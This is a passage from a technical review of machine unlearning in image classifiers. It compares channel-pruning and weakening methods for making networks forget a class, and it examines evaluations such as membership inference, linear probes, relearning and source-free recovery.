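Here s_f and s_r are a weight's importance to the forget and retained data, measured as the absolute value of the weight times its loss gradient. At w = 1 this is the plain difference, and as w grows, the retained data count for less. At w = 2, a weight can be selected even when it is up to twice as important to the retained data as to the forget data.

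They forget random images instead of a class, but their way of measuring damage would also suit class unlearning. For each forgotten image, they use the model's own features to find the most similar retained image of the same class, then measure accuracy on these matched images. Over eleven settings on CIFAR-10, they report consistently less damage when the scores include the retained data. In class unlearning, the matched images would have to come from other classes, such as trucks when the model forgets automobiles.

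### How the scores disagree

A small example with a ten-class model and three channels shows how differently these methods treat channels that classes share. In this example, each channel's activation is the same at every position, and the average channel has an activation of 0.5 for every class. The balance rule marks a channel for any class on which its activation is at least 2. The TF-IDF column leaves out the denominator, which is the same for all three channels.

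| Channel | Forget class | Retained classes | Difference | Ratio | TF-IDF | Balance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 on one, 0 on eight | 2.67 | 9 | 3.90 | spares it |
| B | 3.0 | 1.0 on all nine | 2.00 | 3 | 0 | prunes it |
| C | 0.3 | 0.03 on all nine | 0.27 | 10 | 0.72 | does not mark it |

The difference, the ratio and TF-IDF all rank channel A above channel B for pruning, whereas the balance rule prunes B and spares A. The better choice depends on what damage the model's owner can accept. Pruning A might destroy one retained class, which would lower average retain accuracy by at most 11 points but could be unacceptable if that class matters. Pruning B might slightly weaken all nine retained classes. The ratio ranks channel C first, even though C contributes little to the forget class.

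### Comparing combinations of channels

These scores all look at one channel at a time. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, in *Selective Amnesia using Contrastive Subnet Erasure for Class Level Unlearning*, also consider how channels vary together. They average each feature map to one number per image and rescale the channels so that all have a mean of 0 and the same spread. They then look for weighted combinations of channels, v, that vary much more on forget images than on retained ones:

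$$r(v) = \frac{v^{\top}\Sigma_f\, v}{v^{\top}\Sigma_r\, v}$$

Each matrix Σ records how strongly every pair of channels varies together, one on forget images and the other on retained images. A small term added to Σ_r keeps the calculation stable. The method takes the k combinations v_1, …, v_k with the highest ratios r_1, …, r_k and gives channel c the score

$$s_c = \sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j\, v_j[c]^2$$

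where v_j[c] is the channel's weight in combination j. High-scoring channels move towards their mean activation instead of towards zero, so the later layers still receive a typical input.

This would be close to a channel-by-channel ratio if the channels varied independently, but it has an advantage when they are correlated. Suppose two channels have a correlation of 0.9 on retained images and −0.9 on forget images. Each channel varies equally on both groups, so a separate ratio for each is 1 and neither looks specific to the forget class. The difference between the two channels, however, varies 19 times as much on forget images, so Contrastive Subnet Erasure gives both channels high scores. But it can only weaken whole channels, so with its usual settings it would remove over 90% of the variation in both, including the shared variation that the retained classes may need.

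Pramanik and colleagues also tested which retained images to use. They made a ResNet-18 forget the CIFAR-10 class "airplane", and forget accuracy was 2% in every case:

| Retained images in the comparison | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15% of birds and ships | 94% |
| 10% of birds and ships | 93% |
| 5% of birds and ships | 85% |
| Trucks and cats | 81% |
| None | 76% |

Birds and ships worked better than trucks and cats, probably because they share more features with aeroplanes. Birds, for example, have wings and often appear against the sky. The method used images from only two retained classes, but the retain accuracy covers all nine. This suggests that a few classes similar to the forget class can represent all the retained ones, although the result is for only one forget class.

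### What data each method needs

| Method | Forget images | Retained images |
|---|---|---|
| UnAct | one or more | none |
| Balance rule | one | at least one of every class |
| TF-IDF | enough for class averages | enough for averages of every class |
| Activation difference | a few | a mixed sample |
| Forget-to-retain ratio | a small set | a small mixed set |
| Contrastive Subnet Erasure | the whole class | 10% of two or three similar classes |

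The balance rule needs the fewest images per class, but it needs images from every class. TF-IDF also needs every class, though Wang and colleagues designed it for training spread over many devices, where each device can send its average activations and keep its images private. The difference and the ratio treat the retained classes as one group, so they don't need separate labels for those classes. This makes the data easier to collect, but it is also why both can miss a channel shared with one similar class. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* states that one to five images are usually enough. This probably means per class, since five images can't represent nine retained classes.

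Contrastive Subnet Erasure needs the most forget images because it estimates how hundreds of channels vary together, which can't be done from a single image. But its use of similar classes could help the balance rule. For a CIFAR-100 model with 64 channels in a layer and δ = 0.08, protecting the channels of all 99 retained classes leaves an expected 0.001 channels to prune. Protecting only those of the three most similar classes leaves about four of the five marked channels if the classes are independent, and fewer if they overlap strongly. The owner could find the similar classes by checking which other logits are highest on the forget images, and would then need only three retained images for the scores. Nobody has tested this version with α, and the other 96 classes would have no direct protection, so the owner would need to check their accuracy class by class.

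## What pruning does to the forgotten class and to the rest of the model

Once the balance rule has chosen the channels, Xu and colleagues simply remove each one's filter. How far this silences a channel depends on the steps around the filter. In the last layer of ResNet-18, the filter's output z goes through batch normalisation, the network adds the value r that arrives through the shortcut, and a ReLU follows. The channel's output at one position is

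$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(r + \frac{w(z-\mu)}{\sigma} + b\Big)$$

where μ and σ are the recorded mean and spread, and w and b are the learned scale and shift. Zeroing the filter makes z zero, but the constant b − wμ/σ and the shortcut's r both remain. Zeroing w and b as well removes the constant and leaves r. UnAct instead multiplies the filter, w and b by a factor γ between 0 and 1. As Muizz and colleagues show, the normalised term then becomes γ[w(γz − μ)/σ + b]. Suppose that z = 0.4, r = 0.5, w = 1, μ = −0.3, σ = 0.5 and b = 0.2:

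| Edit | Normalised term | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Zero the filter | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Multiply filter, scale and shift by 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Zero filter, scale and shift | 0 | 0.5 |

Here, zeroing only the filter leaves more of the channel's output than weakening the filter, scale and shift together does. Xu and colleagues describe pruning as removing the filter's weights and don't mention the scale and shift, so the pruned channels in their ResNets may still output a constant.

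The constant is the same for every image, so it carries no information about any particular one, but it can still affect predictions. A channel that ranks high for the forget class usually has a large positive weight for that class, so a positive constant in the channel raises the forget class's logit on every image, including images of the retained classes. A negative constant can cancel part of the shortcut's signal. If μ were 0.3 instead of −0.3, the constant would be −0.4 and the output 0.1, lower than after zeroing all three parts.

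Editing the filter cannot remove r. UnAct also weakens the classifier's weights for the channel, which shrinks whatever arrives through the shortcut. Deleting the channel is harder, because the network can add the shortcut to a block's output only if both have the same number of channels. *PruneForget* uses a pruning method that groups the layers linked this way and removes the matching channel from all of them.

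Weakening a channel can come very close to zeroing it. With γ = 0.01, the normalised term in the example falls from 1.6 to 0.008. Muizz and colleagues found that the exact value of γ made little difference below some threshold, but values above it gave worse results. Their best settings used a γ of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, 0.1 on CIFAR-20 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. Using a larger γ on datasets with more classes is consistent with classes sharing channels more heavily there, although the number of channels and rounds also differed.

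### Pruning the channels for one fish

The central test of Xu and colleagues avoids these complications by using AlexNet and VGG13, whose standard versions have neither batch normalisation nor shortcuts. Both networks were already trained on ImageNet, and the class to forget was the tench. Xu and colleagues computed α for the tench in the last convolutional layer, then pruned a growing proportion of that layer's channels. They did this three times, starting with the highest-scored channels, the lowest-scored channels or random ones, and measured accuracy on the tench and on the other classes.

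Pruning the highest-scored channels made tench accuracy fall steeply until the proportion pruned reached the mark 6, and it stayed near zero after that. If that mark means 6 per cent, it corresponds to about 15 of AlexNet's 256 channels in that layer and 31 of VGG13's 512. Pruning the same proportion of random or lowest-scored channels left tench accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy on the other classes fell gradually as more channels were pruned.

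The comparison with random channels is stronger evidence that α finds channels the tench class depends on than the comparison with channels that lower the tench's score. Both networks have fully connected layers after the last convolution, so the result also extends beyond the simple design in which α is just a class weight.

Xu and colleagues conclude that some parameters are associated only with the class to forget. The test can't establish this, because it averages the damage over all the other classes. If pruning had also reduced accuracy on ten similar classes from 70% to zero, average accuracy over the 999 retained classes would have fallen by only 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on other fish would have been a better check. The test also covers only one forget class, so it doesn't show how often α works this well.

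### Forgetting one attribute of a face

For their main accuracy results, Xu and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as baldness. They trained ResNets on two or three attributes at a time and pruned them with the balance rule.

| Attribute to forget | Accuracy on it | Accuracy on the retained attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | 67.55% → 0% | Mouth slightly open: 92.50% → 91.56% |
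| Mouth slightly open | 92.50% → 0% | Bald: 67.55% → 66.56% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.18% → 0% | Mouth slightly open: 90.19% → 90.07%; no beard: 96.11% → 95.78% |
| No beard and eyeglasses | 96.73% and 97.43% → 0% | Smiling: 85.56% → 83.06% |

Forgetting one attribute cost the others less than a point. Forgetting two at once cost 2.5 points on the one that remained.

The same experiment compares pruning with retraining, SSD and two methods that fine-tune the model. All four score 0% on every attribute, including the ones they should retain. Xu and colleagues explain that these methods work on whole images. Every photograph in CelebA has a label for every attribute, so the methods treat every photograph as containing the target. Deleting all the photographs leaves nothing to train on, and Xu and colleagues put the resulting model's accuracy at 0%.

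These zeros result from how the comparison defines the forget set and are little evidence about the methods. If the forget set is the whole dataset, SSD, for instance, assigns each weight the same importance for the forget images as for all the data. With the threshold multiples Foster and colleagues published, all 5 or more, it would change no weights, and accuracy would stay at 67.55% for baldness and 92.50% for open mouths. A fairer version of retraining would keep all the photographs and drop only the unwanted attribute's label. The retrained model would learn the other attributes normally and be a useful reference for the pruned one.

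The 0% that Xu and colleagues report on the forgotten attribute is probably the share of people with the attribute whom the model recognises, rather than its accuracy over everyone. An overall accuracy of 0% would mean that the model had kept all the information, since reversing its yes-or-no answers would make every one right. A model that knew nothing would be right about half the time if the two answers were equally common. The figure for baldness, 67.55%, supports this interpretation. Only about 2% of the people in CelebA are bald, so a model that always answered "not bald" would be right 98% of the time. As an overall accuracy, 67.55% would be very poor, but it is plausible as the share of bald people that a model finds.

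On this reading, 0% means that the model always outputs "no". After forgetting "no beard", it would classify every clean-shaven face as bearded, which is a systematic error rather than a lack of knowledge. Setting that output to "no" by hand would give the same 0% without pruning any channels. The results for the retained attributes are also weaker on this reading, because they don't count false positives. A damaged model that predicted eyeglasses for everyone would score 100% on eyeglasses. The small losses in the table are encouraging, but accuracy on people without each attribute would also have to stay high.

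Pruning took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds, too little time for any fine-tuning, so these results show the effect of pruning alone. Even with preparation included, the procedure was at least 130 times faster than retraining. Preparation took 33 and 34 seconds for the models with two attributes, and 71 and 123 seconds for those with three. Scoring two or three attributes on one image each should take far less than half a minute, so building the graph probably took most of the preparation time. The model's owner can prepare before any removal request arrives, because each class's list of important channels is the same whichever class is removed.

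### Removing people from street scenes and kitchens

Xu and colleagues also pruned two networks that find several objects in one photograph, aiming to make both forget the class "person". The first, DeepLabv3, assigns every pixel to a class. After pruning, it could no longer outline a person precisely, but its outline of a bus was essentially unchanged. The second, YOLOv5s, draws boxes around objects. In two example photographs, the pruned network no longer detected people but still found objects such as horses and ovens.

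These results appear only as pictures, which are much weaker evidence than the accuracies on faces. A few examples can't show how many people the networks still detect or how many other objects they now miss. The usual measure for segmentation is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class, averaged over a test set. This measure would be especially useful for objects that often appear with people, such as bicycles, since the network may use the rider to recognise the bicycle.

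### Whole classes, once and repeatedly

The best recent figures for editing channels without any training afterwards come from UnAct. It weakens channels by activation instead of pruning them by α, so it shows what this kind of edit can achieve rather than how well α chooses. Muizz and colleagues removed one class at a time from a ResNet-18, using all of its training images. UnAct, SSD and its label-free variant, LFSSD, all brought forget accuracy to 0%, so they differ only in retain accuracy:

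| Retain accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.16% | 85.15% | 77.31% |
| Retrained model | 95.60% | 85.69% | 77.71% |
| UnAct | 95.59% | 84.90% | 76.56% |
| SSD | 95.44% | 85.43% | 77.20% |
| LFSSD | 95.66% | 85.45% | 77.33% |

UnAct's distance to retraining, Δ, is 0.08, 0.80 and 1.15 on the three datasets. (Earlier comparisons use 0.79 and 1.14 for the last two, from a rerun on a different graphics card.) On CIFAR-10, UnAct raised retain accuracy above the original model's, because the model no longer predicts the forget class and so correctly labels some retained images it had mistaken for that class. On the other two datasets, damage to shared channels outweighed this gain, and SSD and LFSSD came closer to retraining.

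Muizz and colleagues tuned each method on the same classes that they report, which makes all three methods look better than they should, so they also tested classes that they hadn't used for tuning. UnAct's settings still worked on these classes, with a Δ of 1.25 for "baby" and 0.04 for "lamp" in CIFAR-100. SSD also did well with its tuned settings. With its published defaults, however, removing "baby" left a retain accuracy of 72.8%, 6.1% or 2.0%, depending only on how many images the code processed at a time.

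An edited model with a Δ near zero may still label forgotten images differently from a retrained one. On CIFAR-10, UnAct matched the retrained model's label on only 31.4% of them, compared with 65.5% for SSD and 62.5% for LFSSD. Muizz and colleagues attribute this to how weakening a channel interacts with the frozen statistics of batch normalisation. Channel pruning may have a similar problem even without frozen statistics. Suppose a network should forget trucks, and a network retrained without them would label them automobiles. If the pruned channels respond to wheels, pruning removes the feature that makes a truck resemble an automobile, and the network may label it a ship instead.

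A model's owner may receive more than one request. Muizz and colleagues tested this by removing five classes one after another, each from the model that the previous edit had produced. They repeated this for five orders of classes per dataset. UnAct's forget accuracy on the classes removed so far never exceeded 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20, but its effect on the retained classes varied greatly:

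| Classes removed | UnAct retain, CIFAR-10 | UnAct retain, CIFAR-20 | UnAct retain, CIFAR-100 | SSD forget, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.2% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 85.0% | 75.4% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 96.1% | 83.7% | 74.1% | 63.3% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 80.4% | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 70.1% | 70.8% | 76.1% |

The rise on CIFAR-10 is normal, because telling five classes apart is easier than telling nine apart. In the one order with a retrained model for comparison, the model retrained without the five classes reached 97.92% and UnAct reached 98.1%. On CIFAR-20, retain accuracy held for about three requests and then dropped, to 59.6% in the worst order. Each request can weaken up to 120 of the last block's 512 channels, so five requests could weaken every channel in the block. On CIFAR-100, five requests can weaken at most 260 channels, and retain accuracy fell more steadily.

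SSD failed in the opposite way on CIFAR-10. Its average forget accuracy after two to five requests was almost identical to the 47.5%, 63.3%, 71.3% and 76.0% expected if it had forgotten only one of the requested classes and still recognised the rest at 95%. Shrinking more weights is unlikely to have restored the first class, so the later requests probably did very little. SSD's threshold on CIFAR-10 was close to the point where it stops editing anything, and the first edit may have pushed the importance scores past that point. On CIFAR-100, SSD was the better method. Its average forget accuracy never exceeded 0.5%, and its retain accuracy stayed at about 77%.

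Xu and colleagues don't test successive unlearning requests. Their balance rule should become more permissive with each one, since a forgotten class no longer needs protection and the channels it shared with later targets can be pruned. But each edit also changes the network, so the precomputed lists of important channels become less accurate. Recomputing them before each request would add about a minute or two for the face models.

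UnAct's single-class settings don't suit removing several classes at once. With five classes, its Δ was 84.76 on CIFAR-10, 60.51 on CIFAR-20 and 43.66 on CIFAR-100. SSD did even worse. Xu and colleagues' procedure scores each class separately, which may be why it could forget two face attributes together.

### How much of the forgetting is fine-tuning

Many pruning methods train the network again after the edit, which makes it hard to tell what the pruning did. Wang and colleagues report accuracy both before and after this step. They pruned the channels with the highest TF-IDF scores for one class, then fine-tuned on the other classes:

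| Network and dataset | Retain accuracy after pruning | After fine-tuning | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 20.79% | 86.40% | 86.33% |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 11.11% | 86.42% | 86.38% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 11.11% | 89.72% | 89.62% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 5.38% | 57.17% | 57.11% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 1.02% | 58.78% | 58.96% |

Forget accuracy was 0% after pruning in every case, but this is not evidence of selective forgetting, because pruning had destroyed the whole classifier. A retain accuracy of 11.11% is one in nine, which is what a network scores if it gives the same label to every image from nine equally large classes.

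Their test with two forget classes also supports this. They pruned a ResNet20 to forget CIFAR-10's class 0 and then class 9. After the first pruning, accuracy over the two classes fell from 88.70% to 2.10%. Accuracy on class 9 was therefore at most 4.2% before the pruning had targeted it.

Fine-tuning then restored performance on the retained classes to the level of a retrained model. In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues report that this was 7.9 to 11 times faster than retraining, measured in rounds of training. That count includes fine-tuning but not scoring or pruning. The pruned network is therefore a much better starting point than random weights, but Wang and colleagues didn't fine-tune an unpruned network for comparison, so the speedup doesn't show that pruning was necessary.

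In *CoUn*, Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025) took a ResNet-18 trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned it on every class except trucks, without pruning. Forget accuracy fell to 0%, and test accuracy on the other classes was 94.99%, compared with 95.14% after retraining. Fine-tuning took compute equivalent to about 40 epochs, compared with 182 for retraining. The two models also mislabelled trucks in similar proportions. The retrained model labelled 69.32% of them "automobile", 13.47% "airplane" and 12.60% "ship", while the fine-tuned model gave 70.29%, 12.38% and 13.12%. They conclude that fine-tuning alone can handle class forgetting.

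Fine-tuning has this effect because none of the remaining images is a truck. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the truck logit on such an image equals the probability the model gives to "truck", which is always positive, so every training step pushes the truck logit down. Truck images activate many of the same channels as automobile and ship images, so their truck logits fall as well.

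The five epochs of fine-tuning that Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR could therefore have caused much of the forgetting. Fine-tuning may not explain all of it, because five epochs are far fewer than 40 and the effect also depends on the step size. Running the same five epochs on an unpruned copy would show how much forgetting fine-tuning causes on its own. The tench and face tests don't have this problem, and neither does UnAct, which never trains the network after editing.

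### Learning to prune and forget together

*PruneForget*, from September 2026, makes a network smaller and removes data from it in one procedure. It first computes a sensitivity score for each channel:

$$S_k = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert \nabla_k L_{\text{uniform}}(\text{forget})\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla_k L(\text{retained})\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here ∇_k denotes the gradients for all the weights tied to channel k, L_uniform measures how far the predictions on forget images are from an even spread over the classes, and L is the ordinary loss on retained images. The small ε prevents division by zero. A high score means the channel strongly affects predictions on the forget images but has little effect on the retained loss. Unlike α, the score directly compares the channel's effects on the two groups of images.

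The procedure then trains the network for 100 epochs, shrinking the channels with high scores while raising the loss on forget images and lowering it on retained ones. Next, it divides each channel's general importance by its sensitivity and prunes the half of each layer's channels with the lowest ratios. Another 100 epochs of training repair the network and continue the forgetting. The final ResNet-18 has 2.80 million parameters instead of 11.17 million and needs about a quarter of the original computation.

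The reference for removing one CIFAR-10 class is a model retrained without that class and then pruned to the same size. *PruneForget* differed from it by an average of 0.14 points in accuracy across the forget, retained and test images, and took 984 seconds, compared with 2,241 for the reference. But ordinary pruning with no unlearning objective differed by only 0.15 points, took 989 seconds and also had a forget accuracy of 0%. For five classes, both methods had an average difference of 0.07 points. The ordinary version must have trained only on retained images, since it would otherwise have kept the class. Its 200 epochs of training therefore caused nearly all the forgetting, and the sensitivity score added almost nothing.

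The sensitivity score matters more when the forget set is a random half of the training images, spread over all ten classes. Ordinary pruning then had an average gap of 0.78 points, and *PruneForget* had 0.06. Replacing *PruneForget*'s sensitivity scores with random numbers raised the gap to 1.09. The remaining images still include every class, so training on them can't remove one, and the result depends more on which channels are pruned. When the forget set is a whole class, the choice of channels matters most if the owner can't train the network afterwards, for example because the retained images are gone.

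## Whether the class is erased or only no longer predicted

Xu and colleagues tested for erasure by attacking their pruned classifiers. The first attack, membership inference, uses a model's outputs to predict whether an image was in its training data. They trained 20 "shadow" models to imitate the target, then trained a small network to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on their own training images from those on other images. Against ResNet20 models, with class 3 as the forget class, the attack succeeded 95.62% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.91% on CIFAR-100 before unlearning. After unlearning, its success rate was 0% on both, the same as for retrained models.

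The second attack, model inversion, tries to construct a picture of a class from the model alone. Xu and colleagues ran it on a ResNet-18 that had to forget the handwritten digit 3. The attack produced only dark, jumbled images, as it did on a retrained model.

The membership inference test followed five epochs of fine-tuning and the inversion test followed one, so neither isolates the effect of pruning. Both also depend on the model's output for the class, and a network can stop predicting a class while its earlier layers still distinguish it from the others. Xu and colleagues' plot of a VGG11 network illustrates this, since the layer before the last separated the classes about as well as the final layer did. They don't repeat the plot for a pruned network, so it gives no evidence that pruning breaks up the forget class's cluster.

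### Masking one logit

Muizz and colleagues show that a model can reach a forget accuracy of 0% without erasing the class. They set the classifier's weights for the forget class to zero and its bias to −10,000, and changed nothing else. The model can then never predict the class, but every channel works exactly as before. This logit mask has a distance to retraining, Δ, of 0.09 on CIFAR-10, 0.25 on CIFAR-20 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100. It is about as close to retraining as SSD and LFSSD, and closer than UnAct on CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100. It also needs no images. Muizz and colleagues therefore treat a low Δ as evidence only that the model no longer predicts the class and still classifies the others well.

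The mask would probably also withstand Xu and colleagues' two attacks, inversion and membership inference. Inversion adjusts an image by following the gradient of the class output, but a masked logit is the same for every image, so its gradient is zero. Xu and colleagues similarly attribute their own dark images to the attack having little gradient information to use. Membership inference uses only the outputs, and the mask makes the forget class's probability zero for every image.

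A low membership rate can indicate that an unlearned model differs from a retrained one. Muizz and colleagues used an attack based on entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. It labelled 30.4% of the forget class's training images as members for the retrained CIFAR-10 models, 17.1% for CIFAR-20 and 7.2% for CIFAR-100, although those models had not been trained on the images. A retrained model may confidently classify an automobile as a truck, and the attack treats confident predictions as evidence of membership. For models unlearned with UnAct, SSD and LFSSD, the rate was at most 0.9%, lower than for the retrained models.

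Lowering the bias of the forget class is a milder form of masking. Hatami and colleagues found that several unlearning methods pushed this bias strongly negative in a five-layer network made to forget the cat class. Pruning a convolutional filter changes the features and leaves the classifier's bias as it was, so it does more than mask the class, but this doesn't show how much information about the class remains in the other channels.

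### Reading the class from the features

A linear probe can test whether the features before the final layer still distinguish the forget class. Muizz and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the 512 pooled features of each edited ResNet-18 to separate the forget class from all the others. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random forget-class image above a random image from the retained classes. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

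| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| SSD | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| LFSSD | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| Retrained | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.956 |

A probe trained on UnAct's features scored 0.989 on CIFAR-20 and 0.985 on CIFAR-100, where it scored slightly higher than on the original model's features. These scores alone don't show that the model kept what it had learned about the class, because models retrained without the class also score at least 0.956. Features learned from trucks and ships are enough for a probe to pick out automobiles once it is trained on labelled examples.

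A high AUROC alone therefore can't show that a model has kept the class. Comparing the score with a retrained model's is more informative, although the scores are all close to 1. On CIFAR-10, the probe puts 0.8% of image pairs in the wrong order with the original model's features and 2.3% with the retrained model's. SSD's features give the same error rate as the original model's, so by this measure SSD removed almost nothing.

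Methods that only weaken channels tend to do badly on the probe because it first rescales every feature to the same spread. This undoes any uniform weakening, so a channel at a hundredth of its strength can be as useful to the probe as before. Pruning removes a channel's signal permanently, so it might do better on this test than UnAct. But the balance rule is designed to keep channels that the forget class shares with other classes. A probe could still use those channels, but Xu and colleagues didn't run one.

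### How quickly the class comes back

Relearning gives a clearer contrast with retraining. Muizz and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models for ten steps, each on five forget images mixed with retained ones, and then measured forget accuracy:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| UnAct | 36.8% | 33.2% | 83.6% |
| SSD | 68.1% | 41.3% | 40.2% |

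The retrained models learned almost nothing about the class in ten steps, so the edited models must have already contained most of what they regained. On CIFAR-100, UnAct's model ended slightly above the original's 81.0%, which is possible because forget images make up a far larger share of these batches than of ordinary training data.

Neither UnAct nor SSD is consistently harder to reverse. UnAct's model recovered more slowly than SSD's on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20 but much faster on CIFAR-100. This may be partly because UnAct weakens the selected channels far more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. In the transformer ViT-B/16, five steps brought UnAct's forget accuracy back to 87.3% and SSD's to 33.6%, while the retrained model stayed at 0%.

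Muizz and colleagues draw no conclusion from the version of the test with only one forget image per step, because fine-tuning damaged even the retrained models. Those models' retain accuracy after 50 steps was 40.6% on CIFAR-10 and 4.4% on CIFAR-100.

A logit mask would also pass the relearning test without erasing the class. At the paper's learning rate of 0.01, ten steps would barely change the mask's bias of −10,000, so forget accuracy would stay at 0% even though the features are untouched. Slow relearning is therefore good evidence of erasure only if the final layer isn't blocking the class. Giving every model, including the retrained one, a new final layer before the test would remove that problem.

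Pruned channels may be harder to restore than weakened ones. In a network such as AlexNet, zeroing a filter and its bias makes the input to the ReLU exactly zero. Standard software treats the ReLU's slope there as zero, so no gradient reaches the filter and fine-tuning can't restore it. The network would have to relearn the class through its remaining channels. This protection is weaker in ResNet-18, where the shortcut can keep the ReLU's input positive and let a gradient reach the filter. Xu and colleagues report no relearning test on either kind of network.

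### Recovery without any images

Someone who wants the class back may not need images of it. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, assume access only to the unlearned model and the identity of the forget class. They adjust the final layer using artificial feature vectors, leave the rest of the network alone, and use real images only to measure the result. These are their average forget accuracies over the ten CIFAR-10 classes in ResNet-18:

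| Method | After unlearning | After recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| Retraining | 0.0% | 32.7% |

Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a deliberately incompetent model on the forget images, and DELETE also works by imitation. Both removed the class from the predictions but left it almost entirely recoverable. SalUn trains the model to give forget images wrong labels, but changes only the weights with the largest gradients. SCRUB pushes the model's outputs on forget images away from the original outputs.

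In the last row, a model that never saw the class still reached 32.7%, because its general features happen to separate the class to some extent. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model reached 46.7%, higher than SalUn's 35.7%. Dehghani and colleagues therefore count only accuracy above that of a model retrained without the same class as evidence that some trace of the class remains. They also consider how much retain accuracy is lost in recovering the class, since a final layer that labels everything "automobile" would recover automobiles perfectly.

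Fine-tuning did about as well as retraining on CIFAR-10. That is mildly encouraging for Xu and colleagues' classifiers, which they fine-tuned after pruning, but it would support the fine-tuning rather than the choice of channels. None of the ten methods compared prunes channels. Failure to recover a class with this test also doesn't prove erasure, because the test changes only the final layer and can miss information in earlier layers.

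### Whether choosing the weights makes a difference

SalUn assumes, much as Xu and colleagues do, that gradients can locate the parts of a network that matter to a class. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested what selecting weights by their gradients contributes. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 models on wrong labels for the forget class and correct labels for the rest. The three conditions differed only in which weights training could change: those SalUn selects, an equal number chosen at random, or all of them.

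Forget accuracy fell to 0% in all three. To measure what remained, Habbati and colleagues averaged the features of five forget images into a prototype and counted how many other forget images they could identify by closeness to it. They ran ten forget classes per dataset with three random seeds:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's selection | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random selection | 93.9% | 26.7% |
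| All weights | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the differences due to the selection were statistically within the margin of 5 percentage points that Habbati and colleagues had set in advance, and all three conditions left the class far more recoverable than retraining did. On CIFAR-100, the prototype results varied too much between classes to show much. A linear probe gave steadier results, with the three conditions equivalent to within 0.6 points. The probe recognised 92.5% of forget images after SalUn, against 87.4% after retraining, so the apparent match between SalUn and retraining in the table is misleading.

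Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence to where the gradients are concentrated. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient on the forget images lies in the last two groups of layers and the classifier, so any selection changes the network in much the same place. When they froze the last group and the classifier and trained only the earlier layers, forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%, but a probe could still detect the class. Training the earlier layers can therefore also stop the network from predicting a class, but it didn't erase the class here.

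Their second explanation is less convincing. They argue that SalUn's selections are barely specific to a class because the selections for two different classes overlap heavily. But each selection contains half the weights, so two random selections would share 50% of their weights, and the measured overlap on CIFAR-10 works out to about 57%. Selections that differ this much could still be specific to their classes. The experiment with random weights is better evidence because it measures the outcome directly.

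This result concerns fine-tuning under a mask, not pruning. A mask limits which weights training can change, but training can reach the same goal through many different weights. Pruning only removes the selected channels, with no training afterwards to make up for a poor selection. When Xu and colleagues pruned random channels instead of those with the highest α, the network still recognised tench, so the choice of channels clearly matters for the prediction. Testing whether it also matters for what remains in the features requires a separate comparison, with high-α and random channels pruned until forget accuracy is equally low.

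### Where the forgotten images go

The labels a model assigns to forgotten images can also distinguish it from a retrained model. On CIFAR-10, the logit mask agrees with the retrained model on 62.4% of these images, about twice UnAct's 31.4%. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 45.0% and 27.8%. By this measure, the logit mask is closer to retraining than UnAct, even though it is the crudest method and UnAct edits the features. Muizz and colleagues used a single seed, so it isn't clear how often two retrained models would agree with each other, and 62.4% may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

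Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turned this kind of difference into a membership test for whole classes. For each retained class, such as "truck", they train a simple classifier to tell from the truck logit alone whether an image shows a truck. They then apply it to the forget images and record the share it labels as trucks. They first do this with retrained models to find the nearest class, the one whose classifier accepts the largest share of the forget images. They then repeat the measurement on the unlearned model and compare the two shares.

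With automobiles as the forget class on CIFAR-10, the share of automobile images accepted as trucks was 90.1% for retrained models, 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.7% after SCRUB and 6.5% after SalUn. Anyone who knows that a model retrained without automobiles accepts most of them as trucks can easily tell that the SCRUB and SalUn models have unlearned something. The low shares don't mean that these models still contain a usable representation of automobiles. Training on random wrong labels, for example, spreads automobiles over many classes and so destroys a resemblance to trucks that retraining would have kept.

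Their remedy, Tilted REWeighting (TREW), fine-tunes the model towards a better guess at what a retrained model would answer. For each forget image, it sets the probability of the forget class to zero and gives the other classes the target

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r_y}$$

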